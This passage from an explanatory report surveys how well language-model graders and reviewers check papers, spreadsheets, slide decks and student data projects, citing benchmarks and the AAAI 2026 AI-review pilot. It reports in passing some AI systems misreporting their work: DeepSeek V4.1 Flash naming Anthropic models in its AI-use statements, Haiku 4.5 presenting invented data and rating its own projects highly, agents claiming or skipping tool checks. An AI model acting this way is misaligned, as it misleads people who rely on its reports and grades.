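To check numbers, two models from different companies each list statements that arithmetic can test, such as table totals, and the software keeps those that both list. Another model then reads each passage without seeing the extracted number and reports the number printed there. If the numbers match, a fixed Python function does the calculation. In the speedup example, 13 hours is 780 minutes, and 780/200 = 3.9, so "6 minutes" fails the check.

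To check mathematics, one model translates the main equations into code. A model from another company checks that the code matches the paper and that any standard formulas are correct, since a valid derivation can start from a wrong formula. Computer algebra then tests whether the equations hold, and a separate program checks the units.

To check citations, the system selects up to ten important claims, depending on the paper's length, and later up to three more that look suspicious. It downloads the cited papers and has a model judge each claim using only the attached paper.

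The fourth module looks for general problems, using models from three companies.

### How much do tools add?

The table shows detection rates with the detailed prompt. Skepthical uses its own version of the same instructions.

| Papers | System | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | Claude, single call | 20.9% | 79.1% | 55.0% | 58.1% | 53.3% |
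| Astrophysics | Claude Code | 26.7% | 91.1% | 71.4% | 55.6% | 61.0% |
| Astrophysics | GPT-5.5, single call | 18.2% | 79.5% | 75.6% | 72.7% | 61.3% |
| Astrophysics | Skepthical | 46.7% | 80.0% | 73.8% | 82.2% | 70.6% |
| Machine learning | Claude, single call | 57.8% | 84.4% | 77.8% | 68.9% | 72.2% |
| Machine learning | Claude Code | 60.0% | 86.7% | 71.1% | 75.6% | 73.3% |
| Machine learning | GPT-5.5, single call | 57.8% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 84.4% | 81.1% |
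| Machine learning | Skepthical | 53.3% | 91.1% | 77.8% | 84.4% | 76.7% |

On astrophysics, tools raised Claude's detection rate by about eight points. The gain came mostly from numbers and mathematics, which a script can check. The choice of model mattered about as much, since GPT-5.5 without tools did as well as Claude with them.

Tools made almost no difference on the machine-learning papers. These were shorter and had a median of five displayed equations, compared with 12 in astrophysics, so a script had less to check. GPT-5.5 had the highest score, but its lead over Skepthical was not statistically significant.

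Skepthical's lead on astrophysics is harder to interpret because the system combines models from three companies and makes many more calls. The researchers did not test an equally expensive group of models without the compulsory checks. They did examine which part of each review contained the detected errors. The numbers module identified 27 of the 36 numerical errors that Skepthical found, but the mathematics module identified only 7 of the 31 mathematical errors. Most of these turned up in the general reading, so computer algebra explains little of the score.

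### A longer prompt changed what the agent did

The next table shows how Claude's detection rate changed with the prompt. The 471-word medium prompt names the four kinds of error to look for and gives a brief example of each.

| Papers | System | One sentence | Medium prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | Claude, single call | 36.7% | 52.5% | 53.3% |
| Astrophysics | Claude Code | 28.8% | 53.1% | 61.0% |
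| Machine learning | Claude, single call | 43.9% | 65.9% | 72.2% |
| Machine learning | Claude Code | 34.4% | 66.7% | 73.3% |

With the one-sentence prompt, Claude Code read the PDF and wrote its review. With the detailed prompt, it typically took nine turns and sometimes as many as 26. Its detection rate rose by 32.2 points on astrophysics and 38.9 on machine learning.

Tools can't explain all of that gain, because the detailed prompt also raised the rate for a single call by 16.6 and 28.3 points. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from telling the model what to look for. The agent also used tools inconsistently. It wrote 21 multi-line scripts across 60 astrophysics reviews, so at least 39 reviews had none. It never ran Wolfram's computer-algebra program, despite being encouraged to in the detailed prompt.

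Naming the checks in the prompt is an easy first step for an operator. The medium prompt produced about three quarters or more of Claude Code's total gain. With the same prompt, GPT-5.5 found 68.9% of the astrophysics errors in a single call, statistically indistinguishable from Skepthical's 70.6%. But 17.1% of GPT-5.5's flags were false alarms, compared with 2.8% of Skepthical's.

More checking also takes more money and time. On astrophysics papers, the detailed prompt raised Claude Code's cost from $0.33 to $1.73 per paper and its median time from 1.4 to 8.7 minutes. Skepthical cost $2.41 and took about 24 minutes.

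Research on tasks other than peer review also finds that models are poor at deciding when to call a tool. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) compared whether models needed a tool for arithmetic questions with whether they called one. The two didn't match in 26.5% to 54.0% of cases, depending on the model.

Models can also use tools too often. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), they did so by default, and prompts that discouraged tool use reduced calls even on hard tasks that needed them. Telling a grader to perform a particular check is probably safer than telling it to use tools more or less often.

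### Optional and compulsory checks

Requiring a check can help a grader find more errors, most clearly with citations. In astrophysics, Claude Code could download the cited papers but never did, and it found 26.7% of the citation errors. Skepthical was required to download them and found 46.7% (21 of 45).

Skepthical's citation module identified 11 of those 21 errors. The other 10 amount to 22% of the planted citation errors, close to the share that systems without retrieval found. This suggests that reading the cited papers accounts for most of the lead. The module missed errors mainly because it hadn't selected the altered claims for checking.

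Skepthical had no such advantage on machine learning. Someone who knew the field could have rejected 14 of the 45 citation errors there without opening the source (for example, a well-known method credited to the wrong paper), compared with 4 of 45 in astrophysics. The models also seemed to have learned the machine-learning literature better, since their detection rates were higher there even for errors that should have required checking the source.

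Requiring retrieval therefore helps most when the model doesn't already know the material. A submission's unpublished data files are an extreme case. No model can have learned their contents in training, so a grader that doesn't open them can only guess what they contain.

### Why are mathematics flags the least reliable?

With the detailed prompt, Zubeldia and colleagues judged these shares of each system's flags on the clean papers to be clearly wrong:

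| System | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, single call | 5.2% | 11.5% |
| Claude Code | 3.5% | 6.8% |
| GPT-5.5, single call | 3.4% | 13.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, single call | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| Skepthical | 2.8% | 4.0% |

A smaller share of Claude's flags were false alarms with tools than without them, though the counts are small. A grader's false-positive rate can rise even when it raises fewer false alarms. On machine learning, the detailed prompt reduced GPT-5.5's false alarms from 12 to 9, but its total flags fell from 131 to 69, so the rate rose from 9.2% to 13.0%.

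Half of all false alarms were mathematics flags. Among the stronger systems, 30% of these flags were wrong on astrophysics and 67% on machine learning, compared with 3% of general flags. One likely reason is that a single misread symbol or unstated convention can make a correct equation look wrong. Mathematical complaints are also easier to disprove than, say, complaints about an unclear method, so the gap may partly reflect how the researchers judged the flags.

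Skepthical's own mathematics module judged the mathematics flags from every system, so any mistakes it makes affect the 30% and 67% figures. It may also favor Skepthical, because Skepthical's flags from that module have already passed a similar test.

### What the benchmark leaves out

The benchmark is small, with short papers from a single day in each field. A researcher checked the detection results for only one paper and agreed with the automated panel on 127 of 132 decisions. In the other five, the panel credited a detection that the researcher rejected, so the published rates may be slightly high.

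None of the four error types is specifically about figures, and the test included no data files or code from the papers' authors. "Running code" here means writing a short script to check what appears in the paper. The benchmark therefore doesn't show how well a grader would inspect a dataset or rerun an analysis.

*AJ-Bench* compared graders with and without tools on 516 attempts at computer and web-search tasks. Without tools, the graders saw only a record of each attempt, while tools let them inspect the resulting files, databases and applications, or search the web. With tools, F1 rose from 59.0 to 72.4 for GPT-5 mini and from 64.5 to 77.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

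Scores also improved with more tool turns, but not consistently with more reasoning effort. A stronger model could still make up for a lack of tools. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without them, higher than GPT-5 mini with them. All of these are older models.

### Running the authors' code

*FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that can run a paper's own code, search the literature, work through derivations and examine the experimental design. The study compared it with other graders on 300 papers in which annotators had labeled claims as supported, flawed, questionable or unverified.

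| System | Flawed or questionable claims marked as supported | Flawed or questionable claims flagged | Supported claims marked as supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, single call | 29.6% | 43.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Code (Opus 5.0) | 16.8% | 68.9% | 80.4% |
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 15.3% | 70.6% | 81.7% |
| FactReview (GPT-5.5) | 6.8% | 76.4% | 77.6% |

Claude Code and Codex had FactReview's verification instructions and could run code, but they chose their own steps. FactReview assigns specific checks to each claim and marks the claim as supported only if at least two thirds of the applicable checks provide enough evidence.

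Running code explains little of FactReview's lead, because only 28 of the papers had a code repository. The system could prepare the software and files for 19 of these and completed an experiment for 14, but it obtained usable evidence for only 8. When the researchers switched off code execution, the share of flawed or questionable claims that FactReview accepted in these 28 papers rose from 6.5% to 8.0%, an increase of about eight claims out of 510.

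How FactReview reaches a verdict mattered more. A language model judges whether each piece of evidence is sufficient, and then an ordinary program applies fixed rules to assign each claim a status. When a language model assigned the status instead, using the same evidence and rules, the rate of claims wrongly marked as supported rose from 6.8% to 12.4%. Much of FactReview's advantage over Codex may therefore come from applying the rules consistently, not from finding more evidence. The comparison may also favor FactReview because its own software proposed the claims, which annotators then checked and expanded.

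Running the code can still settle questions that the text leaves open. One paper claimed that users could use text to control how a generated 3D city looks. FactReview ran the code once with the instruction "university campus" and once with "industrial district", and the program passed the same descriptions to the renderer both times. The single GPT-5.5 call had marked the claim as supported, while Codex and FactReview questioned it.

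### Did the grader run the right thing?

A grader can run many commands without testing the submission. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) had Codex with GPT-6.2 Astra review 300 short Python programs. The agent had to give a verdict and, if it rejected a program, explain the fault and propose a fix. It ran commands in 171 reviews, but in 168 of them it replaced the program with its own corrected version and ran only that. Running the corrected version can show that the fix works, but not that the original was broken.

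The agent rejected the program in all 171 of those reviews, so it approved 117 programs without running them. All 117 were labeled correct, but the agent also rejected 26 of the 143 programs with that label, or 18.2%. Six models without tools wrongly rejected an average of 8.8%. The agent used a different model, so the gap doesn't show that tools made it worse. Some of the programs labeled correct also turned out to have real defects.

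Farrag also gave the six models the results of running each program on the examples in its task description. This lowered false rejections by only 1.5 percentage points. Many disputes involved unusual inputs that the examples didn't cover, so the results didn't address the reviewer's objection.

An agent can test the submitted code by running it. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) gave agents the supplementary files and code that came with papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. One agent suspected that a paper's equation solver would fail on certain inputs, tried one, and got an error. The error confirmed the weakness but did not show that it had affected the published results.

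Access to so many files also caused problems. The papers had a median of 18 code files, and one had 8,285. Scientists who rated the reviews found that agents lost track of material across long papers and supplementary files, which was one of the three main causes of incorrect criticism. The study did not test agents without the files for comparison, so it can't show whether access helped overall.

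As with unread files, the log of tool calls is a better guide to what the grader did than the review is. *ToolFailBench* (2026), a test of tool use, counts a tool as skipped if the model writes out a call in its answer but never executes it. For a grader that runs code, the log should also show that it ran the submitted program and not a version it had rewritten.

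## How well do models grade spreadsheets, slide decks and student data projects?

LLM graders agree closely with experts about office files when a rubric breaks the work into narrow checks and the grader can open the files. They agree with experts much less often about which of two finished files is better. On student data projects, seven models' marks differed from teaching assistants' marks by an average of 14 to 48 points out of 100. In a separate test on one AI-written project, most planted faults barely changed the score, even though the graders had a record of the code running.

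### Why office files need two views

Text extraction drops an office file's charts and layout, and page images hide its formulas, so a grader needs both views.

A model that grades only extracted text can miss visual defects in PDFs and slide decks. In *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) found stray black squares in more than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced. Such squares often appear when a font lacks a character, but text extraction can still recover that character from the file, so the extracted text may look fine.

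The researchers then told GPT-5 to render its files as images and check the layout, among other instructions. It inspected its files this way in 97% of runs, up from 15%. The black squares disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. GPT-5 had already been able to inspect its files but rarely did, much like the coding agent that wrote no checking scripts until it had a detailed prompt.

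In a spreadsheet, the fault is more likely to be behind the numbers, where a picture can't show it.

### Does the total update?

Suppose a company asks for a three-year revenue forecast as a spreadsheet, and one rubric criterion reads "the total updates when the growth rate changes". Revenue in 2026 was $100 million (cell B2), and the growth rate is 5% (cell B1). Three people submit workbooks that look identical:

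| Cell | Displayed value | Workbook A | Workbook B | Workbook C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B3, 2027 revenue | 105.00 | =B2*(1+B1) | 105.00 | 105.00 |
| B4, 2028 revenue | 110.25 | =B3*(1+B1) | 110.25 | 110.25 |
| B5, 2029 revenue | 115.76 | =B4*(1+B1) | 115.76 | 115.76 |
| B6, total | 331.01 | =SUM(B3:B5) | =SUM(B3:B5) | 331.01 |

Only workbook A meets the criterion.

A text-only grader usually receives just the displayed values. It can confirm that revenue grows by 5% a year and that the total is right, but it can't tell the three workbooks apart. If the converter exports formulas, the grader can trace them and answer correctly.

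An image-only grader sees the same numbers, plus borders and colors. Finance spreadsheets often use blue for inputs and black for formulas, so the colors may help the grader tell them apart. But the spreadsheet's author can type in every number and still make them all black.

An agentic grader can open the file and read the formulas, but it still needs the right test. If it only checks whether B6 contains a formula, it will reject workbook C but wrongly pass workbook B. It should trace the total back to B1, or change B1 to 10% and recalculate, which changes the total in workbook A to 364.10 and leaves the other two at 331.01. Common Python tools for editing spreadsheets change the cell without updating the results, so a grader that doesn't reopen the file in a program such as LibreOffice could mark a working forecast as broken.

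Typed-in results are a problem in AI-made spreadsheets. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on the work of junior investment bankers. Claude Opus 4.6 produced spreadsheets that looked promising, but most of the key values were typed in instead of calculated with formulas, which is unacceptable in banking. Human graders can miss this too. When the researchers questioned bankers who had compared pairs of AI-made files without a rubric, many admitted that they had forgotten to check for formulas.

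### Three comparisons with human graders

Three benchmarks measure how often an LLM grader agrees with professionals about office files.

In *GDPval* (October 2025), experts compared unlabeled files made by models and by other professionals. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. An experimental grader based on GPT-5 did the same task and agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

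The measure gives partial credit for ties. Each verdict counts as 1 if the model's file is better, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the human's file is better, and

agreement = 1 − |human verdict − grader verdict|

averaged over all comparisons. A grader that called every comparison a tie would therefore score at least 50% without opening a file. Measured from that floor, the GPT-5 grader did about three quarters as well as a second expert.

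Patwardhan and colleagues excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because their grader couldn't judge them reliably. The grader had no internet access, could run only Python and processed sounds other than speech poorly. It also lacked some fonts, so a few files rendered differently than they would with those fonts installed.

BankerToolBench (April 2026) has 100 tasks that call for financial models, slide decks and reports, and each takes a banker five hours on average. Bankers wrote a rubric of about 150 pass/fail criteria per task. The agentic grader can run code, open the files and look up market data, and it receives a guide to the standards that bankers learn in training. It matched human verdicts 88.2% of the time, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.76. Bankers agreed with each other 84.6% of the time, with kappas between 0.69 and 0.82.

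MKA (November 2026) uses GPT-6 Luna as its grader. For each criterion, the model returns a verdict, a reason and the files it relied on. Its agreement with experts was 96.2% on 50 tasks, each graded by three experts. Singh and colleagues found that these experts agreed with each other on 99.8% of criterion judgments.

The grader in MKA erred mostly in how strictly it read the criteria. It sometimes gave credit for a correct number in the file even though the author's final answer was different, and it overlooked missing labels if the content seemed right. It also rejected some acceptable answers because their wording or structure differed from the rubric, or because it had read the code of an interactive page without running it.

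### Why these percentages can't be ranked

| Benchmark | What the grader decides | Grader and humans | Between humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Which of two whole files is better | 66% | 71% |
| BankerToolBench | Whether a file meets each of about 150 criteria | 88.2% | 84.6% |
| MKA | Whether a file meets each of about 71 criteria | 96.2% | 99.8% |

The results in the table come from different tasks, so they are not evidence of steady progress. A grader choosing between two files in GDPval must weigh accuracy against style, layout and relevance, and experts often disagree about the balance. An MKA criterion usually gives the expected value and the tolerance, so experts rarely disagree. The study also concentrated on the most heavily weighted criteria, which cover facts, numbers and structure. BankerToolBench falls in between because some of its criteria require a banker's judgment.

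The MKA grader's 96.2% agreement with experts looks weaker when compared with the human baseline. The grader disagreed with an expert 3.8% of the time, about 19 times as often as two experts disagreed with each other (0.2%). At its rate, the grader would give two or three wrong verdicts on a typical MKA rubric. Some of these errors cancel out, and the grader's total scores correlated closely with the experts' (0.97), but a single wrong verdict matters if the criterion is essential.

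The BankerToolBench grader's lead over the human figure is also hard to interpret. Suppose two bankers make mistakes independently and agree 84.6% of the time. If each gives the right verdict with probability a, then

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.846

which gives a ≈ 0.92. If the 88.2% measures agreement with a perfectly reliable set of verdicts, the grader is slightly less accurate than one banker. If it measures agreement with one fallible banker, the grader's own accuracy would be about 96%. The same 88.2% can therefore describe a grader that is worse or better than a person, depending on who supplied the reference verdicts.

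Agreement also depends on how different the files are. Lau and colleagues asked bankers which of two files they preferred overall, without telling them which model had made each. Bankers who expressed a preference chose GPT-5.4 over Grok 4, which scored much lower, 97.8% of the time, but over Claude Opus 4.6, which had a closer score, only 75.9% of the time. On formatting alone, they chose GPT-5.4 over Claude Opus 4.6 51.7% of the time, which is close to chance. Patwardhan and colleagues similarly found that agreement was highest for the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's.

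### How fixed checks and model judgment fit together

A program can check some requirements without a language model, such as whether a file exists or a cell contains a formula, and it gives the same answer every time. Judging whether a slide is cluttered is harder to program. Two 2026 benchmarks combine programmed checks with grading by a language model, but weight them in opposite ways.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EVOCOWORK*, used 240 tasks, with 60 each for presentations, documents, spreadsheets and workflows that combine several file types. For presentations and 36 of the combined workflows,

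score = 0.7 × fixed checks + 0.3 × visual judgment

The fixed checks cover facts, formulas, editable structure and consistency between files. The model judges only appearance, such as spacing and balance. The remaining workflows, and all documents and spreadsheets, use only fixed checks.

Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DuMateBench*, built 200 tasks from real user sessions on a commercial agent platform. Their formula is

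score = 0.3 × fixed checks + 0.7 × model judgment

Here the model judges both content and appearance. It is given evidence suited to the file type, such as extracted text, spreadsheet formulas or rendered pages, and scores each criterion from 0 to 4.

The weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose one deck passes every fixed check but gets 0.5 from the model, and another passes half the checks but gets 1.0. EvoCowork's formula gives the first deck 0.85 and the second 0.65, while DuMateBench's formula swaps those scores.

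The difference in weights makes some sense because the fixed checks test different things. In DuMateBench, 93% of the 1,257 checks test whether a file exists, has a valid format or contains required content. A forecast with faulty logic could pass nearly all of these, so the model has to catch the fault. EvoCowork's programs check for more of these faults, which leaves less for the model to grade.

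Fixed checks can still be wrong. Liu and colleagues ran theirs on empty folders, which should have scored zero. An empty folder scored between 5% and 20% on 15 of the 60 spreadsheet tasks, and 10% or 25% on seven of the 60 document tasks. This can happen when marks are awarded for leaving the original files unchanged, since an agent that does nothing also leaves them unchanged.

Three people with professional experience also marked 60 outputs of each type. The automatic score differed from the agreed human score by an average of 3.8 points out of 100 for spreadsheets, 7.4 for combined workflows, 8.5 for documents and 9.6 for presentations. Spreadsheet scores were the closest despite the credit for empty folders. Real submissions rarely consist of an empty folder, so the two tests measure different weaknesses. The sample also included many outputs that scored zero, which are probably easy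 to agree on.

In another test, the researchers replaced working formulas with constant ones on seven spreadsheet tasks, and the score fell from 1 to between 0.75 and 0.79. A forecast like workbook C might score just as well, even though a banker would consider it unusable.

### Marking student data projects

A data project contains most of the material that text-only grading handles badly: code, a dataset, tables and plots. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026) tested seven models on an assignment for third-year statistics students. Each student chooses a research question, finds and cleans a dataset, analyzes it in R or Python, and writes a paper of 5 to 20 pages with graphs and tables.

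The models marked 56 real student projects that teaching assistants had already marked. The comparison covers 22 rubric items worth 100 points.

| Grader | Average size of difference | Average difference (minus = harsher) | Correlation with assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 13.9 | −10.2 | 0.69 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (50 projects) | 14.0 | −6.3 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22.3 | −21.3 | 0.71 |
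| GLM-5.3 Flash | 27.7 | −26.9 | 0.68 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41.0 | −40.9 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41.4 | −41.2 | 0.74 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 48.1 | −48.1 | 0.61 |

On average, every model gave lower marks than the assistants did. For GPT-6 Sol, the two difference columns match, so it marked almost every project lower than the assistant did.

The models whose marks were closest to the assistants' marks weren't always the best at ranking projects. Claude Haiku 4.5 was 14 points off on average but had the lowest correlation with the assistants, while Claude Opus 5.5 was 41 points off and had the highest. An instructor could correct much of the error in Opus's low marks by adding the same number of points to each, but that wouldn't fix Haiku's ranking.

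The test put the models at a disadvantage because they had a slightly different rubric from the assistants and no execution report (a record of whether the code ran and the paper rendered). In the version of the rubric that Alexander used for AI-written projects, a paper that doesn't render loses all the marks on five items worth 21 of the 108 points. Even if a grader had wrongly assumed that every student's paper failed to render, that would probably explain less than half of a 41-point gap.

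The assistants' marks aren't a perfect standard either. Some students had never written code before the course, and an assistant may credit progress or effort that a model applying the rubric literally would not.

### What happened when graders knew whether the code ran?

Alexander supplied execution reports only for projects written by AI, so the study can't show whether the reports would have brought the models' marks closer to the assistants'. It does show how the graders behaved when they had the reports.

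The same seven models each wrote 21 projects. A program then ran every script in a fresh environment, tried to produce the paper as a PDF and recorded any errors. In 107 of the 147 first submissions, the scripts ran and the paper rendered. Each grader received the files and the program's report.

The graders still gave the same submissions different average scores, from 55% to 78%, but they mostly agreed on the order. Excluding Haiku 4.5, the correlations between graders' marks were 0.78 to 0.99. Some of this agreement was easy to reach because the projects ranged from broken to polished. When one grader marked the same final submission three times, its scores differed by about four points on average.

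Alexander then took one final submission that ran and had scored well, made seven copies, and planted one fault in each. Each model graded every copy three times, with an execution report. The table shows average scores out of 100.

| Planted fault | All seven graders | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Sol | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 82 | 92 | 100 |
| Random numbers presented as downloaded earthquake data | 14 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
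| Model lacks an adjustment that the paper describes | 90 | 77 | 77 | 100 |
| Wrong main result in the headline | 92 | 82 | 87 | 100 |
| Test script that tests nothing | 92 | 80 | 88 | 100 |
| Wrong organization named as the data source | 93 | 83 | 90 | 100 |
| Causal claim based on a model of association | 93 | 85 | 86 | 100 |
| Reference to a missing table | 95 | 84 | 93 | 100 |

The invented data had a large effect because the rubric gives zero overall to any project that uses generated data in its main paper. Six graders applied the rule every time, but Haiku 4.5 gave the project full marks.

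Most of the other changes were no larger than the usual variation between repeated gradings. The clearest exception was the missing adjustment, a discrepancy between the paper and the code, which lowered the mark by 15 points with GPT-6 Sol and 11 with GPT-6 Luna. A wrong main result lowered the mark by only three points on average. Opus 5.5 didn't lower its mark for that error, and it gave a slightly higher mark to the project with the unsupported causal claim.

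An execution report is useful for finding projects whose code fails to run, but it does little to reveal these faults, because most of them don't stop the code. A test script that tests nothing will finish without an error, and so will an analysis with a missing adjustment.

These scores don't show how many faults the graders noticed, because a grader may have described a fault accurately in its comments and deducted only a point or two. Cross-references, for example, are worth one point out of 108, so a missing table could hardly affect the total. The test also used only one project.

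### Marks for plots that nobody looked at

The graders in Alexander's study received all the files as text, with or without an execution report, and never saw the finished PDF or the figures. The rubric awards four points for graphs and tables that are clear, well sized, well colored and properly labeled, so the graders had to score these qualities from the code that draws the plots.

Code can show that a plot has axis titles and which colors the author chose. It is much less informative about whether the labels overlap, one extreme value squeezes the others into a corner, or the curve rises or falls. The curve's direction often depends on the data, which the graders also lacked. A student who describes a downward trend as upward could therefore lose no marks, unless a table or another sentence reveals the trend.

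The obvious improvement is to render the paper and give the grader the page images along with the code. This would make visible faults easier to catch, but the grader could still miss them, because models often overlooked contradictions in figures they had received.

### What do rubrics miss?

A rubric can make grading more thorough, as the bankers found after forgetting to check for formulas. But graders who follow a rubric mostly look for what its author thought to include. Many criteria test whether something is present, which is easier to specify than whether it is true.

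Alexander's rubric gives one point for a statement about the use of AI. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, writing as if a human student had done the project, named Anthropic's models in all 21 of its final submissions and never mentioned DeepSeek. It received the point every time. The graders could not know who had written the projects, and under the rubric they checked only whether a statement was there and what it covered.

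Adding up scores on separate criteria can also hide a fatal problem. Lau and colleagues gave each criterion a weight of 1, 3, 5 or 10, with 10 for those where failure would make the work unacceptable to a client. GPT-5.4, the best model in the study, met a little over half of the weighted criteria on average, but it met every critical one in only 2% of tasks. In a separate exercise, bankers gave 172 ratings to files made by GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, and never rated one as ready to send.

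The total score gives some indication of overall quality. Files that scored at least 80% were 3.35 times as likely as the rest to be rated as needing light edits at most. By comparison, a second banker was 3.68 times as likely to give a file that rating if the first had. The 3.35 figure is probably slightly too high, since the researchers chose the 80% cutoff because it gave the best result on the same ratings.

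Criteria can also depend on each other, which the total score doesn't reflect. In MKA, 29.5% of the criteria list others as prerequisites. If an analyst misreads a chart, for example, a later calculation and recommendation may be based on the wrong number. But the grader judges each criterion separately, so the recommendation can still earn marks if it happens to match the rubric.

Some qualities are hard to turn into criteria. A rubric written in advance can require a report to have a summary of findings, but it is harder to specify which findings the summary should include, because that depends on the results of the research. Alexander expects graders to differ more on research papers, which come with a very open-ended rubric or none.

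### Do models favor their own work?

Alexander notes that earlier studies found that LLM graders tend to favor their own output. This matters to anyone who uses the same model to write a report and judge whether it is good enough.

Alexander's results show the same tendency, but they vary a lot between models. On average, a model scored its own final submission about 9 points higher than the other six graders did.

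| Model | Own mark compared with the other six graders |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +37 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +23 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +8 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | +4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −1 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −7 |

The figures for individual models partly reflect how generously each one grades all work. Opus 5.5 gave its own work a lower mark than the other models did, but it was also the strictest grader overall. If a grader's generosity adds or subtracts a fixed number of points, it cancels out when averaged across all seven models, so generosity alone doesn't explain the 9-point average.

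Models' higher scores for their own work may still have more to do with ability than with favoritism. Haiku 4.5 accounts for more than half of the total, and many of its projects used made-up data. Its first submissions averaged 54% when it graded them itself, 2% when Opus 5.5 graded them and 0% when GPT-6 Sol did. A model that doesn't recognize made-up data as a problem when it writes a project probably won't recognize it when it grades one. In a different kind of test, Haiku also gave full marks to the planted copy with invented data.

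Using a grader from a different company than the model being graded is a simple precaution. Patwardhan and colleagues found that their GPT-5 grader agreed less with experts when it graded work by capable OpenAI models. Singh and colleagues, who work at Google, chose an OpenAI model as their grader so that it wouldn't favor Gemini. The OpenAI model in their comparison, GPT-6 Astra, came last of four, so there was no sign that the grader favored OpenAI's models. Alexander recommends using at least two leading models and running the review at least twice.

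## How do AI reviews compare with human reviews in real use?

Reviews by recent AI models often get higher ratings than human reviews of the same papers, although older models did worse in some studies. The ratings mostly don't depend on whether a reviewer checked the data or code. Human reviewers often don't open those files either. At one large conference in 2019, fewer than half of the reviewers who knew code was available looked at it.

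### One AI review for every paper

The AAAI conference on artificial intelligence received more than 30,000 submissions for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as the year before. Biswas and colleagues ran a pilot in which all 22,977 papers that went to full review got one clearly labeled AI review alongside at least two human reviews. The AI review gave no score or recommendation. The system reviewed all the papers in under 24 hours for less than $1 per paper, using credits that OpenAI donated.

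The reviewing model was GPT-5 at high reasoning effort. Each paper went through these steps:

1. Software resampled the images in the PDF to 250 dots per inch, so that very large pictures wouldn't overfill the context window.
2. The parser olmOCR converted the paper to Markdown, with equations in LaTeX and tables in a structured layout. GPT-5 received both the Markdown and the PDF in every later step.
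3. GPT-5 made five passes over the paper, on its story (the problem, the contribution and whether the evidence supports them), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run Python in the evaluations and correctness passes, and search the web for related work in the significance pass.
4. It combined the findings into a draft, checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims, and revised it.

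The second step was added because GPT-5 misread equations and tables in early tests when it had only the PDF, even though OpenAI's interface supplies a PDF's text as well as its page images. The survey complaints show that adding the Markdown didn't fully solve the problem.

The system's only input from the authors was the paper. It could use Python to recalculate a total or test an equation, but it couldn't rerun an analysis if the data weren't in the paper.

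### Do focused passes find more errors?

Biswas and colleagues built a benchmark called SPECS, named after the initials of the five passes. They used GPT-5.4 to plant 783 faults in copies of 120 papers from the previous year's conference, with one fault per copy. The table compares the number of faults found by the full system, by a single review prompt, and by only the pass meant for that type of fault.

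| Type of fault | Single prompt | Matching pass alone | Final review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 35.3% | 66.7% | 67.3% |
| Presentation | 41.6% | 52.0% | 56.6% |
| Evaluations | 51.6% | 67.3% | 75.5% |
| Correctness | 61.1% | 69.4% | 76.4% |
| Significance | 26.0% | 53.2% | 44.8% |
| All | 42.9% | 61.4% | 63.9% |

The correctness pass could run Python, but it improved the least over the single prompt, and its gain may be due to chance (p = 0.058). The story pass had no tools and gained 31 points. Focused instructions therefore probably contributed more to the improvement than running code did. Similarly, a longer prompt helped Claude even without tools.

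The significance pass found 82 of the 154 faults of its type, but the final review mentioned only 69, so the model dropped at least 13 when it combined its findings.

Two people checked a sample of 35 planted faults. They agreed that 22 were real errors a reviewer should raise and that nine were too minor to mention, and they disagreed about the other four. Some of the faults the system missed may therefore have been ones a sensible reviewer would leave out.

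### What authors and reviewers thought

Authors and program committee members returned 5,834 survey responses, each about one review. They rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). AI reviews did better than human reviews on six of nine criteria. Their largest leads were in identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent hadn't considered (0.61).

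Respondents also thought the AI reviews were more likely than human reviews to overemphasize minor issues (by 0.38 points), make technical errors (0.22), and give wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11). A reviewer can both find more errors and make more, especially if it writes more comments. The most common complaint in the free-text answers was poor judgment of a paper's novelty and importance.

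The overall averages may make the AI reviews look better than they were, because the mix of people rating them was different. Authors supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but 29% of those about AI reviews. Authors seem likely to judge reviews of their own papers more harshly than committee members do, and if so, that mix alone would lower the human average. The AI reviews also couldn't recommend rejection, so authors may have resented them less. Everyone knew which reviews came from AI, and the survey was voluntary.

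Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review found concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it changed their view of the paper.

### Claude Opus 4.8 against paid experts

Conference reviewers are busy volunteers, so an AI system might outperform them without being very good. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, used stronger human reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on faculty members' drafts before journal submission. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey about their use of the service, 88% rated their review as high or very high quality.

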